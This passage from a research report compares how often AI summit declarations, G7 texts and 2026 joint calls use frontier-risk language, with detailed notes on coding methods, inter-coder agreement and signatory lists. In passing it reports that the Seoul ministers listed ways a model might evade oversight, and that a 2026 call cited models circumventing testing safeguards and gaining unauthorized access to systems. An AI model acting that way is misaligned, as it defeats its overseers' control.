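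Albous and colleagues also wrote their codebook before coding their documents, which is the more useful part of their design for measuring change.

### Topic models

A topic model groups similar pieces of text without a preset list of categories. A person then reads the groups and decides what each one is about. BERTopic, a widely used program, converts each piece of text into a series of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups pieces whose numbers are close together.

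Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, applied BERTopic to eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025. Topic models are designed for large collections of texts, so the team split each document into sentences and treated the sentences as a collection. They adjusted the settings until the program identified at least three topic categories in every document. This produced 227 clusters, of which about 14% (roughly 32) weren't coherent enough to interpret. Two experts assigned up to three themes to each remaining cluster and ended up with 100 themes.

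The team also checked the program against hand coding. A legal researcher had read the AI Act and an earlier set of ethics guidelines and found 59 themes in one and 52 in the other. The team compared the outputs on these documents and judged BERTopic more accurate and easier to interpret than an older kind of topic model.

Golpayegani and colleagues concluded that the EU had moved from aspirational ethics towards legal enforcement, with less attention to the environment and the future of work. That's plausible, but the first four documents are recommendations and guidelines from an expert group, while the other four are a law, two sets of official guidelines on applying it, and a code of practice. The researchers recognise that the earlier emphasis fits the non-binding nature of the expert group's documents. The change in themes may reflect the kind of document as much as a change in the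 EU's approach, which is the problem matched pairs are meant to avoid.

Topic models are a poor fit for frontier-risk language because a cluster needs several similar sentences, and a government may warn of catastrophe only once. The New Delhi declaration, for example, has about 900 words, or perhaps 35 sentences. A single warning would probably end up in a cluster about risk in general, or in none. On a collection of long strategies, though, a topic model could help find new terms for the dictionary.

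### Hand coding

In hand coding, people read the documents and apply the codebook. It requires at least two coders, some training and a lot of time. Coders can recognise irony, work out what a pronoun refers to and notice a danger that isn't in the dictionary. But they get tired, and their standards can change between the first document and the fiftieth. The legal researcher who coded the two EU documents created themes while reading. This is a good way to explore a text, but another researcher would probably create different themes, so the counts are hard to reproduce.

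A small and varied collection is a strong reason to code by hand. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) studies how African governments present AI, using 35 speeches, press releases and public statements, along with national strategies and policy frameworks. Iluobe and Selvan rejected topic modelling and supervised classification (where a program learns from examples that people have labelled) because the collection was too small and too mixed in genre, length and language to give stable results. They read every document in full and rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and institutional detail.

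They were right about topic models, and training a classifier on so few documents would also have been unwise. Their objection is weaker for current language models, which can apply a codebook without any training documents.

Their safety ratings can't be used to measure frontier-risk language, either. The ratings cover "ethical, governance, and risk-management concerns", so a strategy could score highly for its treatment of privacy and bias alone. They separate near-term "proximate" risks from longer-term "structural" ones, but the structural group includes the concentration of economic and political power as well as AI with misaligned goals. Cybercrime is proximate in their scheme, while under the codebook above, an AI-enabled attack that shut down a country's hospitals would be severe harm. Their ratings are useful for their own question of how governments balance opportunity against risk.

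### Classification by language models

A language model can do much of what a human coder does. The researcher gives it the codebook and a passage and asks which categories apply. It can process thousands of pages, which makes it attractive for long national strategies. The researcher still needs to check its labels against a sample that people have coded independently, because a model can produce a confident explanation for a wrong label.

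The largest project of this kind began with a pilot in October 2025. Researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents from the AGORA archive by the risks each one covered. Six documents are enough to rule out a bad model, but very few for estimating errors across 24 types of risk, some of which may not appear in any of the six.

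One error did get through in the pilot's summary, which put "governance failure" (rules and oversight failing to keep pace with AI) first among the most covered risks. A note on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the current version of the project, warns that the language model handled that category too poorly for the finding to be reliable. The model may have counted ordinary discussion of governance as discussion of its failure. Another page on the Initiative's site still lists governance failure among the most covered risks.

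A model that misunderstands a definition can repeat the mistake in every document, and the result looks like a finding. This can be worse than random human error, such as a tired coder missing a sentence here and there. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its results as indicative and says a systematic validation study is under way. Its map now covers more than 1,000 documents, most of them from the United States.

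Other projects have published agreement figures for companies and news stories rather than governments. Saeri and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for whether any AI risk was present ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and human coders, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between human coders.

This doesn't show that the model was a better judge than the people, because two people can each agree fairly well with a model while making different mistakes. The low end of the human range also suggests that the task was unclear in places, and agreement with an unreliable coder is weak evidence of accuracy. Deciding whether any risk is present is also easier than choosing among 24 risks. For that choice, Saeri and colleagues used a keyword search to select passages, had the model code them, and had human reviewers check every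 classification of a company on a risk. The weak point is the keyword search, because passages without any of the keywords never reach the model.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, report higher agreement. They labelled 300 summaries of harms from news articles by hand and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort the same summaries into seven risk categories. The average F1 score across the categories was 0.90. Scores ranged from 0.76 for human–computer interaction, which includes loss of human autonomy, to 1.00 for "AI system safety, failures, & limitations".

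Coders can agree on how to apply a definition even if it doesn't capture what the researcher wants to measure. According to Allaham and colleagues, the category with the perfect score included both complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails were easy to break and warnings that AI could annihilate humankind. A model that classified every such story correctly still wouldn't distinguish between the two.

How explicit a passage must be to count also changes the results. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in companies' annual reports, graded references to risk from 1 to 3, with 3 for explicit ones. In 2025, 41.2% of reports had a risk label of any strength, but only 30.3% had an explicit passage. A researcher who used the loose standard one year and the strict one the next would find a drop of about a quarter even if the reports had not changed. The study's rule for coding AI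 agents is also worth copying, because it specifically excludes ordinary workflow automation and tools that assist human decisions so that the model doesn't inflate the count with them.

Scales for long laws don't necessarily work for short declarations. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses the MIT project's 1-to-3 scale. A document counts as having good coverage of a risk only if it describes the risk clearly and specifically in at least several sentences. That's sensible for a statute, but a declaration with a single, hard-fought sentence about catastrophic harm would score poorly.

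The joint texts are short enough to code by hand. Two people can read all three Seoul documents carefully in an afternoon, so a language model would save almost nothing. For national strategies, a model makes more sense as a first reader. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a review of 13 documents about reducing AI risk, offers a workable routine:

1. A person extracts the relevant passages from a document, and someone compares them with the model's selection.
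2. A person reviews each label the model recommends, along with its justification, and accepts or changes it.
3. Several people cross-check the labels for consistency.

Reviewing the model's labels catches false hits but not the passages the model skipped. A random sample won't help much either. If an 80,000-word strategy has 3,200 sentences and 8 of them mention loss of control, a random sample of 100 sentences would contain none of the 8 about 78% of the time. It's more informative to read a few entire chapters, including some where risk language seems unlikely, and compare the results with the model's.

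The published record should include the exact model, its version, the instructions and the date, because a provider can replace a model and the same codebook may then give different labels. Where possible, it also helps to remove titles, dates and country names before coding, because a model may have learned from its training data that Bletchley was the summit about safety, and most human coders will already know it.

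### How far two coders agree

Suppose Coder A and Coder B independently judge the same 100 sentences. Both mark the same 8 sentences as frontier-risk language. A alone marks another 4, B alone marks another 2, and neither marks the remaining 86.

Coders A and B agree on 94% of the sentences, but this is weak evidence of reliable coding because most sentences in a government document have nothing to do with frontier risk and are easy to agree on. Agreement would also have been 94% if A had marked only four sentences and B only two different ones.

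Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement between the coders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the expected disagreement. For two coders and a yes-or-no category, the calculation goes as follows.

1. A and B disagree about 4 + 2 = 6 of the 100 sentences, so *D*ₒ = 0.06.
2. Together they made 200 judgments. The 8 shared sentences account for 16 marks, and the disputed sentences add 6. That makes 22 marks and 178 judgments without a mark.
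3. *D*ₑ is the probability that two judgments drawn at random from the 200 are different. That's 2 × 22 × 178 / (200 × 199) = 7,832 / 39,800, or about 0.197.
4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.06 / 0.197, or about 0.70.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the coders who marked 4 and 2 sentences with none in common, alpha is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance, despite the same 94% agreement. If relevant sentences were common enough that half of all judgments were marks, 94% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.88.

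Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar after whom the measure is named, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80. He considered data between 0.667 and 0.80 good enough only for tentative conclusions, and data below 0.667 too unreliable to use. By his standard, A and B's coding supports only tentative conclusions. These thresholds are conventions, and the right standard depends on how serious a mistake would be.

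Cohen's kappa gives almost the same result here, about 0.69. It estimates chance agreement from each coder's own frequency of marking, while alpha pools the coders' judgments. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing judgments, which helps when not everyone codes every document. Albous and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for the coding of the Gulf strategies and call it substantial agreement, a common label for kappas between 0.61 and 0.80. By Krippendorff's stricter standard, a score of 0.78 would be in the tentative range. A single figure for a whole codebook can also hide poor agreement on one category when agreement on the others is high, so each category needs its own figure.

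With so few relevant sentences, a single disagreement can change alpha a lot. If A had marked one more sentence that B hadn't, alpha would have fallen to about 0.66, below the limit for even tentative conclusions. Whether a study is usable shouldn't depend on one sentence in 100. A larger sample with more relevant passages would help, as would a confidence interval for alpha.

When alpha is too low, the coders should look at the sentences they disagreed about. They may find that one coder counts every mention of human oversight and the other counts only failures of oversight. They can then rewrite the rule, but they have to test it on new sentences. If they discussed the old ones until everyone agreed and then recalculated alpha, it would only measure the agreement they reached through discussion.

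Disagreement between coders also affects the rates. At 25 words per sentence, the 100 sentences have 2,500 words. A marked 12 sentences and B marked 10, so A's rate is 4.8 per 1,000 words and B's is 4.0. If A had coded all the documents from 2023 and B all those from 2026, frontier-risk language would seem to fall by a sixth even if governments had used it just as often. Each coder should therefore work on documents from every year, in random order.

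## What the four summits' texts contain

The word "risk" becomes less frequent with each summit and is absent from the fourth summit's text. The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement each contain several passages that meet the codebook's definition of frontier-risk language, but the Paris and New Delhi texts contain none. Generic safety language lasts longer and is twice as common in the Paris text as in the Bletchley Declaration.

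### The counts

The table covers the body of each text, without titles, section headings or lists of countries. The Bletchley text comes from the UK government, the Seoul texts from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (with the mistyped "AI" corrected), and the Paris statement from the Prime Minister of Canada. The New Delhi text comes from *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India, Belgrade. Removing the country names from the opening sentences of the Seoul texts shortens the leaders' declaration from 682 words to 656 and the Ministerial Statement from 1,771 to 1,715.

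Each cell gives the number of occurrences, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

| Text | Words | "risk" | "safety" | "frontier" | "catastrophic" or "severe" | "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy" | Frontier-risk sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 12 (10.6) | 8 (7.0) | 1 (0.9) | 5 (4.4) | 5 (4.4) |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 656 | 4 (6.1) | 8 (12.2) | 2 (3.0) | 0 | 8 (12.2) | 0 |
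| Seoul annex, 2024 | 405 | 1 (2.5) | 14 (34.6) | 0 | 0 | 3 (7.4) | 0 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 1,715 | 22 (12.8) | 20 (11.7) | 13 (7.6) | 8 (4.7) | 15 (8.7) | 9 (5.2) |
| All three Seoul texts | 2,776 | 27 (9.7) | 42 (15.1) | 15 (5.4) | 8 (2.9) | 26 (9.4) | 9 (3.2) |
| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 | 0 | 7 (8.8) | 0 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2.2) | 0 |

A single coder applied the codebook strictly to produce the last column, so there is no alpha for it. A second coder would probably code a few sentences from Bletchley and Seoul differently. The table leaves out the New Delhi charter on access to AI resources, which a much smaller group endorsed.

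After the New Delhi summit, CEPA claimed that the declaration doesn't use "risk" or "safety". That's correct, and a search for "safe" finds nothing either. CEPA's quotation from the declaration is less exact. CEPA wrote that the signatories noted that "potential security aspects remain important", but they called "deepening our understanding" of those aspects important, which is weaker because it only supports more study.

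### What the passages are about

About ten of the 18 uses of "risk" in the Bletchley Declaration concern frontier AI, and the rest concern AI in general, including its use in housing, employment and justice. Five fairly brief sentences count as frontier-risk language. One warns of catastrophic harm, and another attributes "substantial risks" to deliberate misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The other three cover safety testing and plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The signatories didn't describe how anyone might lose control of a model or what a catastrophe would look like.

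The Seoul ministers never used the word "catastrophic", but went into much more detail. Where the Bletchley signatories had mentioned biotechnology as an area of concern, the ministers wrote about chemical and biological weapons "as well as their means of delivery", and cited the two treaties that ban such weapons. They listed ways a model might evade oversight and asked for more data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Their proposed criteria for assessing a model included its propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities (what it can do).

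The Ministerial Statement doesn't mention cybersecurity, which the Bletchley signatories named as an area of special concern. That omission looks odd now, since hacking is the danger that brought frontier models back to the G7's attention in 2026.

Counting the eight uses of "severe" also overstates the difference a little, because they occur in seven sentences and several repeat the same wording about capabilities that "could pose severe risks". The number of frontier-risk sentences, nine against Bletchley's five, is a better measure of how much more the ministers wrote on the subject.

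The declaration that the leaders endorsed a day earlier contains none of this detail. All four of its uses of "risk" are general. Two are in the phrase "risk-based", and the others are in "broad range of risks from AI" and "the benefits and risks of AI". CEPA's statement that Seoul moved beyond frontier labs to the use of AI across the economy fairly describes the leaders' declaration, but not the Ministerial Statement, which uses "frontier" at a slightly higher rate than the Bletchley text.

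The word "safety" appears four times in the Paris text. Two uses are in one sentence that commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety. The third is in a list of questions for "global reflection", which also includes the need for dialogue, gender equality and consumer protection. The fourth is in the statement that benefiting from AI depends on "advancing Trust and Safety", a phrase technology companies use for their content moderation teams. The only risk the signatories named was to "information integrity". They also noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, which include companies' pledges on severe risks, but they didn't say what those pledges were about.

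The New Delhi declaration's section on "Secure and Trusted AI" takes up 102 of the declaration's 891 words. One sentence in it is very similar to a sentence from Bletchley. In 2023, the signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence uses "security aspects" instead of "risks" and "important" instead of "urgent", but without an account from the negotiators, it's impossible to be sure that someone adapted it from the earlier one.

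The signatories also left "security aspects" undefined. The phrase could refer to criminals using a model to break into a hospital's computers, or to thieves stealing a company's model. Under the codebook, the phrase counts as generic safety language.

The most distinctive word in the New Delhi text is "voluntary", which occurs ten times, or 11.2 times per 1,000 words. That is slightly higher than the rate for "safety" in the Bletchley text. "Voluntary" occurs once in the Paris text, in the reference to earlier commitments, and not at all in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. Its repetition in New Delhi suggests that at least some signatories were anxious to have the text's non-binding status in writing. It doesn't make New Delhi less binding than Bletchley, since nothing in any of these texts is legally binding.

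The New Delhi text also produces a false hit. The dictionary includes "replicat\*" to find warnings about models that copy themselves, but here it matches "replication", which refers to replicating "successful AI use cases across regions".

### How far the trend depends on the method

The rate of frontier-risk sentences fell from 4.4 at Bletchley to zero in Paris and stayed there, but the date of the decline depends on which Seoul text is used. Six months after Bletchley, the rate was zero in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 5.2 in the Ministerial Statement, and 3.2 in all three Seoul texts together.

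Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, eight months after the Seoul summit and three weeks before the one in Paris. His administration can't explain a decline that was complete by May 2024, but it could help explain one that came in February 2025. The date of the decline depends on which Seoul document is counted, so someone could blame or exonerate him by choosing the document selectively.

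Replacing counts with rates can reverse the direction of a change. From Bletchley to the Seoul leaders' declaration, "safety" falls from 12 occurrences to 8, but its rate rises from 10.6 to 12.2 because the later text is much shorter. From Bletchley to the Ministerial Statement, "risk" rises from 18 occurrences to 22, but its rate falls from 15.9 to 12.8.

Rates also have a weakness here, because the Ministerial Statement's long sections on innovation and inclusivity lower its rate without weakening its section on safety. The safety section has 686 words and contains seven of the statement's nine frontier-risk sentences. That section's rate alone is 10.2 per 1,000 words, nearly twice the rate for the whole statement.

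The results for "safety" are especially fragile:

- Leaving out the names of summits and documents cuts Bletchley's rate to 9.7 and the Seoul leaders' to 7.6. The rise between them becomes a fall.
- Three of the 20 instances in the Ministerial Statement have nothing to do with the safety of AI (they concern employees, welfare and disasters). Without them its rate is 9.9, just below Bletchley's instead of just above it.
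- The exact phrase "AI safety" occurs only four times in the Bletchley text, or 3.5 times per 1,000 words. The rate in the Seoul leaders' declaration is three times as high, although the leaders wrote nothing about what could go wrong.

Generic safety language is the most misleading measure. "Safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" together have a rate of 4.4 at Bletchley, at least 7.4 in each Seoul text and 8.8 in Paris. A researcher who counted only these words would conclude that governments cared more about safety in Paris than at Bletchley and lost interest only in New Delhi. Adding these words to a count of "safety" would also hide much of the decline. The combined rate falls only from 15.0 at Bletchley to 13.8 in Paris, even though the Paris text has none of the passages about catastrophe, control and testing.

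Coding the sentences leaves room for judgment. A more generous coder might add three sentences from Bletchley that refer back to dangers in the preceding sentences, including the one on cybersecurity and biotechnology, and two from the Ministerial Statement, on the criteria for assessing a model and on the weapons treaties. Bletchley would then have 8 sentences and the Ministerial Statement 11, with rates of 7.0 and 6.4. The Ministerial Statement's rate is slightly higher under the strict reading but slightly lower under the generous one, so the two are too close to rank. The annex might gain two sentences about testing and joint evaluations, but a generous coder would probably find nothing to add from Paris or New Delhi.

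Small differences in word totals hardly affect the comparison. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) puts the declaration at about 1,300 words, presumably including the title and the list of countries. Using that figure would lower the rate for "risk" from 15.9 to 13.8, still more than ten times the rate in Paris.

The rate for "risk" falls from each summit to the next, whichever Seoul text represents 2024. The Paris and New Delhi texts contain no frontier-risk sentences.

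### Why a significance test doesn't help

Whether the fall from 15.9 to zero is statistically significant depends on what counts as an observation, and neither of the obvious choices works.

If each summit is one observation, there are only four. If their order in time had nothing to do with how often the texts use "risk", four different rates would be equally likely to appear in any of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Only one of those orders falls at every step, so the chance of an unbroken decline is 1/24, or about 4.2%. A test for change in either direction also counts an unbroken rise, which doubles the figure to 8.3%, so even the clearest possible pattern would miss the usual 5% threshold.

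Testing only for a decline could bring the p-value under 5%. But people proposed the decline after reading the texts, so the same four documents can't serve as an independent test of it. The calculation also assumes that each of the four summits was equally likely to come first. The UK government started the series with a meeting about the most serious dangers, which made a high first value very likely.

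The alternative is to treat every word as an independent observation, which gives an implausibly strong result. At the Bletchley Declaration's rate, an 891-word text would contain "risk" about 14 times on average. If each word were an independent draw, the probability of finding none would be *e*^(−14.1), or less than one in a million.

But uses of "risk" cluster, so one decision to leave out a paragraph on frontier AI can remove half a dozen of them at once. The tiny probability confirms that the Bletchley and New Delhi texts differ, which is obvious from reading them, but it doesn't show whether the next declaration would differ in the same way.

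The four texts are all the headline declarations that AI summits have produced, so there is no sampling error in the finding that "risk" occurs 18 times in the first and never in the last. The cause of this difference is uncertain, and the most useful way to investigate it is to look at other joint texts from the same years.

### The G7 from Hiroshima to Evian

The G7 is a good comparison because its membership stays the same while the host changes every year. If frontier-risk language also fell there, the decline at the AI summits is less likely to be due to which countries hosted or attended them.

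According to Kraus, frontier-risk language in G7 texts fell between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It covers testing for biological threats and evaluations of "self-replicating" models, both of which would count as frontier-risk language. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the documents Kraus reviewed covered both risks and benefits. The main concerns in the AI statement from the June 2025 leaders' summit in Kananaskis, Canada, were the strain on power grids and the "risks of disruption and exclusion" for those left behind by the technology, and the statement did not mention biological threats.

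This wasn't because the leaders had lost interest in technology. Digital matters made up 47% of all commitments in the Kananaskis leaders' declarations, the highest share so far, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

Kraus describes G7 documents as mostly enthusiastic about AI from 2016 until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, with a few references to safety and misuse. Concern then rose sharply and faded again by 2025. A series that begins in 2023 therefore begins near a peak in concern, and some of the later decline may be a return to the usual way of writing about AI.

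The G7 documents differ in kind, which weakens the evidence from them. Unlike a statement on prosperity, a code of conduct for developers has to discuss what models might do wrong. Kraus also described the texts in general terms, without a codebook, so his account can't go into the same table as the summits.

The most recent G7 summit, at Evian in France in June 2026, was an ambiguous exception to the pattern. Its *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) refers twice to "frontier artificial intelligence models", a term missing from both the Paris and New Delhi texts. A simple search would also find "risk" nine times and "safety" once, but eight of the uses of "risk" are about matters such as trade and quantum technology, and "safety" occurs only in "social safety nets".

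The passage on AI is about 107 words long. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the "opportunities and potential risks" of AI, and asked the G7's cyber experts to share information about the latest frontier models. The request to the cyber experts comes closest to frontier-risk language, but on a strict reading no sentence qualifies, because the leaders didn't mention severe harm, loss of control or the testing of models.

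The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* explains why frontier models were on the agenda. Cybersecurity experts feared that Anthropic's Mythos could strengthen attacks on the systems it was meant to protect. Days before the summit, Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and the other members wanted a way around the restriction. They saw both the models' dangers and losing access to the best models as problems, and counting the word "frontier" can't separate the two concerns.

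Relying on one Evian text would also repeat the mistake of relying on one Seoul text. IISD's *G7 recommits to development investment finance to drive shared prosperity* (2026) lists several other Evian texts, on subjects from critical minerals to migrant smuggling. Bitter quotes the leaders promising "impartial evaluations" of AI models and "algorithmic systems", a promise that isn't in the statement on growth. It might count as safety testing, but algorithmic systems include the software that selects posts for social media feeds, and the quoted words don't mention a dangerous capability.

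### After New Delhi

Explicit frontier-risk language returned to joint texts a few months after Evian. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation of advanced models. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when models crossed defined capability thresholds. They justified these proposals by citing recent cases in which models had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems.

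The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that they agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. The Japanese article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) says the resulting statement covers unintended behaviour that could lead to loss-of-control scenarios, and misuse of models for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological and radiological purposes.

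Those subjects are close to the ones the Seoul ministers covered, with cyber attacks added. But the French presidency issued the October text as a chair's statement, which summarizes a discussion and carries less weight than a leaders' declaration. Comparing it with the Evian statement would show a jump in frontier-risk language within four months, partly because the October text came from a ministerial meeting on AI security and the Evian text was a leaders' statement on economic growth.

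A meeting in Paris on 9 November produced another joint text, initially signed by six governments. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focusing particularly on cyber and CBRN misuse and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". None of the AI summits' texts in the table contains the exact phrase "loss of control". According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and developers promised to set up ways to interrupt their models' operation.

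The Paris call should go in a separate series of joint texts, along with the September call, because governments endorsed it outside the summits and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same text. Including it in the summit series would turn a fall to zero into a fall followed by a steep recovery. Leaving it out without comment would be just as misleading, since a reader could take the New Delhi declaration for the latest joint text on the subject.

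The Dutch government published the November text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), so a search for the "Paris declaration" on AI can now return either that text or the summit statement of February 2025. The 2026 text has an explicit passage on loss of control, while the 2025 statement doesn't mention frontier AI.

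## What a signature on a joint text says about a country

A government that endorses a declaration accepts all of it, including sentences it would have written differently and omissions it argued against. The list of signatories does not record these disagreements. The fall in frontier-risk language from Bletchley to New Delhi is therefore a change in the texts and cannot be attributed to each signatory, since that would imply that Japan and Rwanda, for example, changed their views by the same amount at the same time.

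The host also has more influence than the other signatories, because it sets the agenda and usually manages the drafting. A change in membership is easier to test than the other possible explanations for the fall.

### The constant panel

The constant panel includes only the governments that endorsed every text in the series. With the Ministerial Statement as the text for the Seoul summit, the panel consists of the EU and 18 countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

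The UK government published the list of countries at Bletchley and, six months later, the list for the Ministerial Statement. The Paris list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada, and the New Delhi list comes from the Indian foreign ministry's AI Impact Summit page. The table groups all 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration by which later texts they endorsed.

| Countries | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
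|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 in the constant panel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil, China, Ireland | No | Yes | Yes |
| Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, UK, US | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | No | No |

Germany and the other 17 countries in the panel each endorsed five frontier-risk sentences at Bletchley, nine in Seoul, and none in Paris or New Delhi. This rules out the simplest version of the membership explanation, in which governments that had endorsed the warnings left and less worried governments replaced them. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

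Using the Seoul leaders' declaration instead would cut the panel to the EU and eight countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea). The conclusion would be the same, but the series would reach zero in Seoul.

The test doesn't rule out an effect from the newcomers. The panel's 18 countries were almost two thirds of the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but only a fifth of those that endorsed the New Delhi one. On these lists, 34 of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, had endorsed none of the earlier ones. If one of them objected to a warning about catastrophic harm, the panel's countries might have dropped the warning to get an agreement.

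A sentence is more likely to be removed from a joint text when more governments have to agree to it. If each government independently has a 90% chance of accepting a particular sentence, and one refusal is enough to remove it, the sentence stays in with probability 0.9^*n*, where *n* is the number of governments. That's 35% for 10 governments, 5% for 28 and less than 0.01% for 90. So a sentence can disappear because the group grew, even if no government became less worried.

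Real negotiations are less strict than this calculation. Governments influence one another, a small country rarely holds up a summit, and a host can publish a text without the governments that object, as France did in Paris. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, agreed on a warning of catastrophe. Still, the calculation shows why a text with 90 endorsers is a poor guide to what any one of them would have written.

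The 18 countries also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because five of them belong to the EU, which endorsed each text separately. All 27 EU members endorsed the Paris statement, and they make up nearly half of the countries that did. Their governments had coordinated beforehand. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), every delegation had voted for the EU's endorsement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

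### Which list of signatories

The totals in news reports differ, so it's worth checking whether the panel depends on the choice of list.

New Delhi's list of signatories grew from 88 to 92 as Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Guatemala and finally Colombia joined. None of the four endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so they can't affect the panel.

The Paris lists are less consistent. The Canadian copy has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, from the human resources magazine HRD, gives both 60 and 64. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* puts the total at 63, including 61 countries, with the UK and US still absent. Only Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia could change the panel, and if they were the three extra countries, it would grow from 18 to 21.

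The list in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries. It leaves out Cambodia, includes Estonia twice, and also includes the AI company Hugging Face and the French university Sciences Po. A program that treated every entry as a government would overcount governments by more than a dozen, but the results for the panel would not change.

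### What the Paris drafts show

Drafts can show when a passage disappeared, which narrows down who might have removed it. The week before the Paris summit, the AI news site Transformer published the full text of a draft statement dated 30 January 2025 in its article *Leaked*.

The draft's passages on safety and risk match the final text word for word. Both texts praise Bletchley and Seoul and name a single risk, to "information integrity". The draft contained no warning about catastrophic harm, so nobody at the summit deleted one from it.

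The date also makes it less likely that the Trump administration was responsible for the omission, because Trump had been in office for ten days. Transformer predicted that his officials would probably refuse to sign the draft because it emphasised diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. If they had been able to get warnings about frontier AI removed, they would presumably have tried to remove the parts they disliked more. A draft from 2024 could settle the question, but none appears to be public.

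The host is a more plausible explanation. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit's preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", and Transformer attributed the statement's omission of these risks to her. That's a reasonable guess, but her opinion doesn't show who wrote or cut which sentence.

The preparations also included a working group on AI governance, made up of 29 states, international organisations, companies and civil society groups. Its French and Indian co-chairs, Verdier and Singh, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it had met for seven months and that its subjects included safety frameworks. Its members therefore could have raised frontier risk well before the US election. It isn't clear whether any of them did, or what happened to any proposals they made.

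EU officials circulated a third version of the text on 7 February. This copy, annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same risk passages as the leaked draft and the final text but differs in one sentence on governance. In that sentence, participants work towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which sounds like the working group's project, whereas in the other two versions they take note of discussions in international forums.

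It's odd for a sentence to appear in the earliest draft, be missing from the next and return in the last. Negotiators may have restored it, or two versions may have been circulating at once. The dates on drafts don't always match the order in which people wrote them, so a researcher shouldn't conclude much from a difference between two copies.

The EU copy also has a footnote that limits the statement to civil uses of AI. Digital Watch reproduces the footnote as a note at the top, but it's missing from the Canadian copy. Because the footnote excludes military AI, the statement's silence on the subject doesn't show that its signatories were unconcerned about it.

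### What the New Delhi drafts show

The EU's copy of the draft New Delhi declaration from the AI Impact Summit, circulated on 10 February 2026, is almost identical to the text that governments endorsed. The draft differs only in that it omits the number of countries, has an empty list of endorsers, and contains spelling and grammar errors that were later corrected (for example, "complimentarily" became "complementarity"). On 13 February, EU officials sent member states a version for the European Commission to endorse on behalf of the EU, which is also substantively the same as the final declaration.

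The wording was therefore settled at least six days before the summit opened. Speeches, protests and conversations during the week can't have influenced it.

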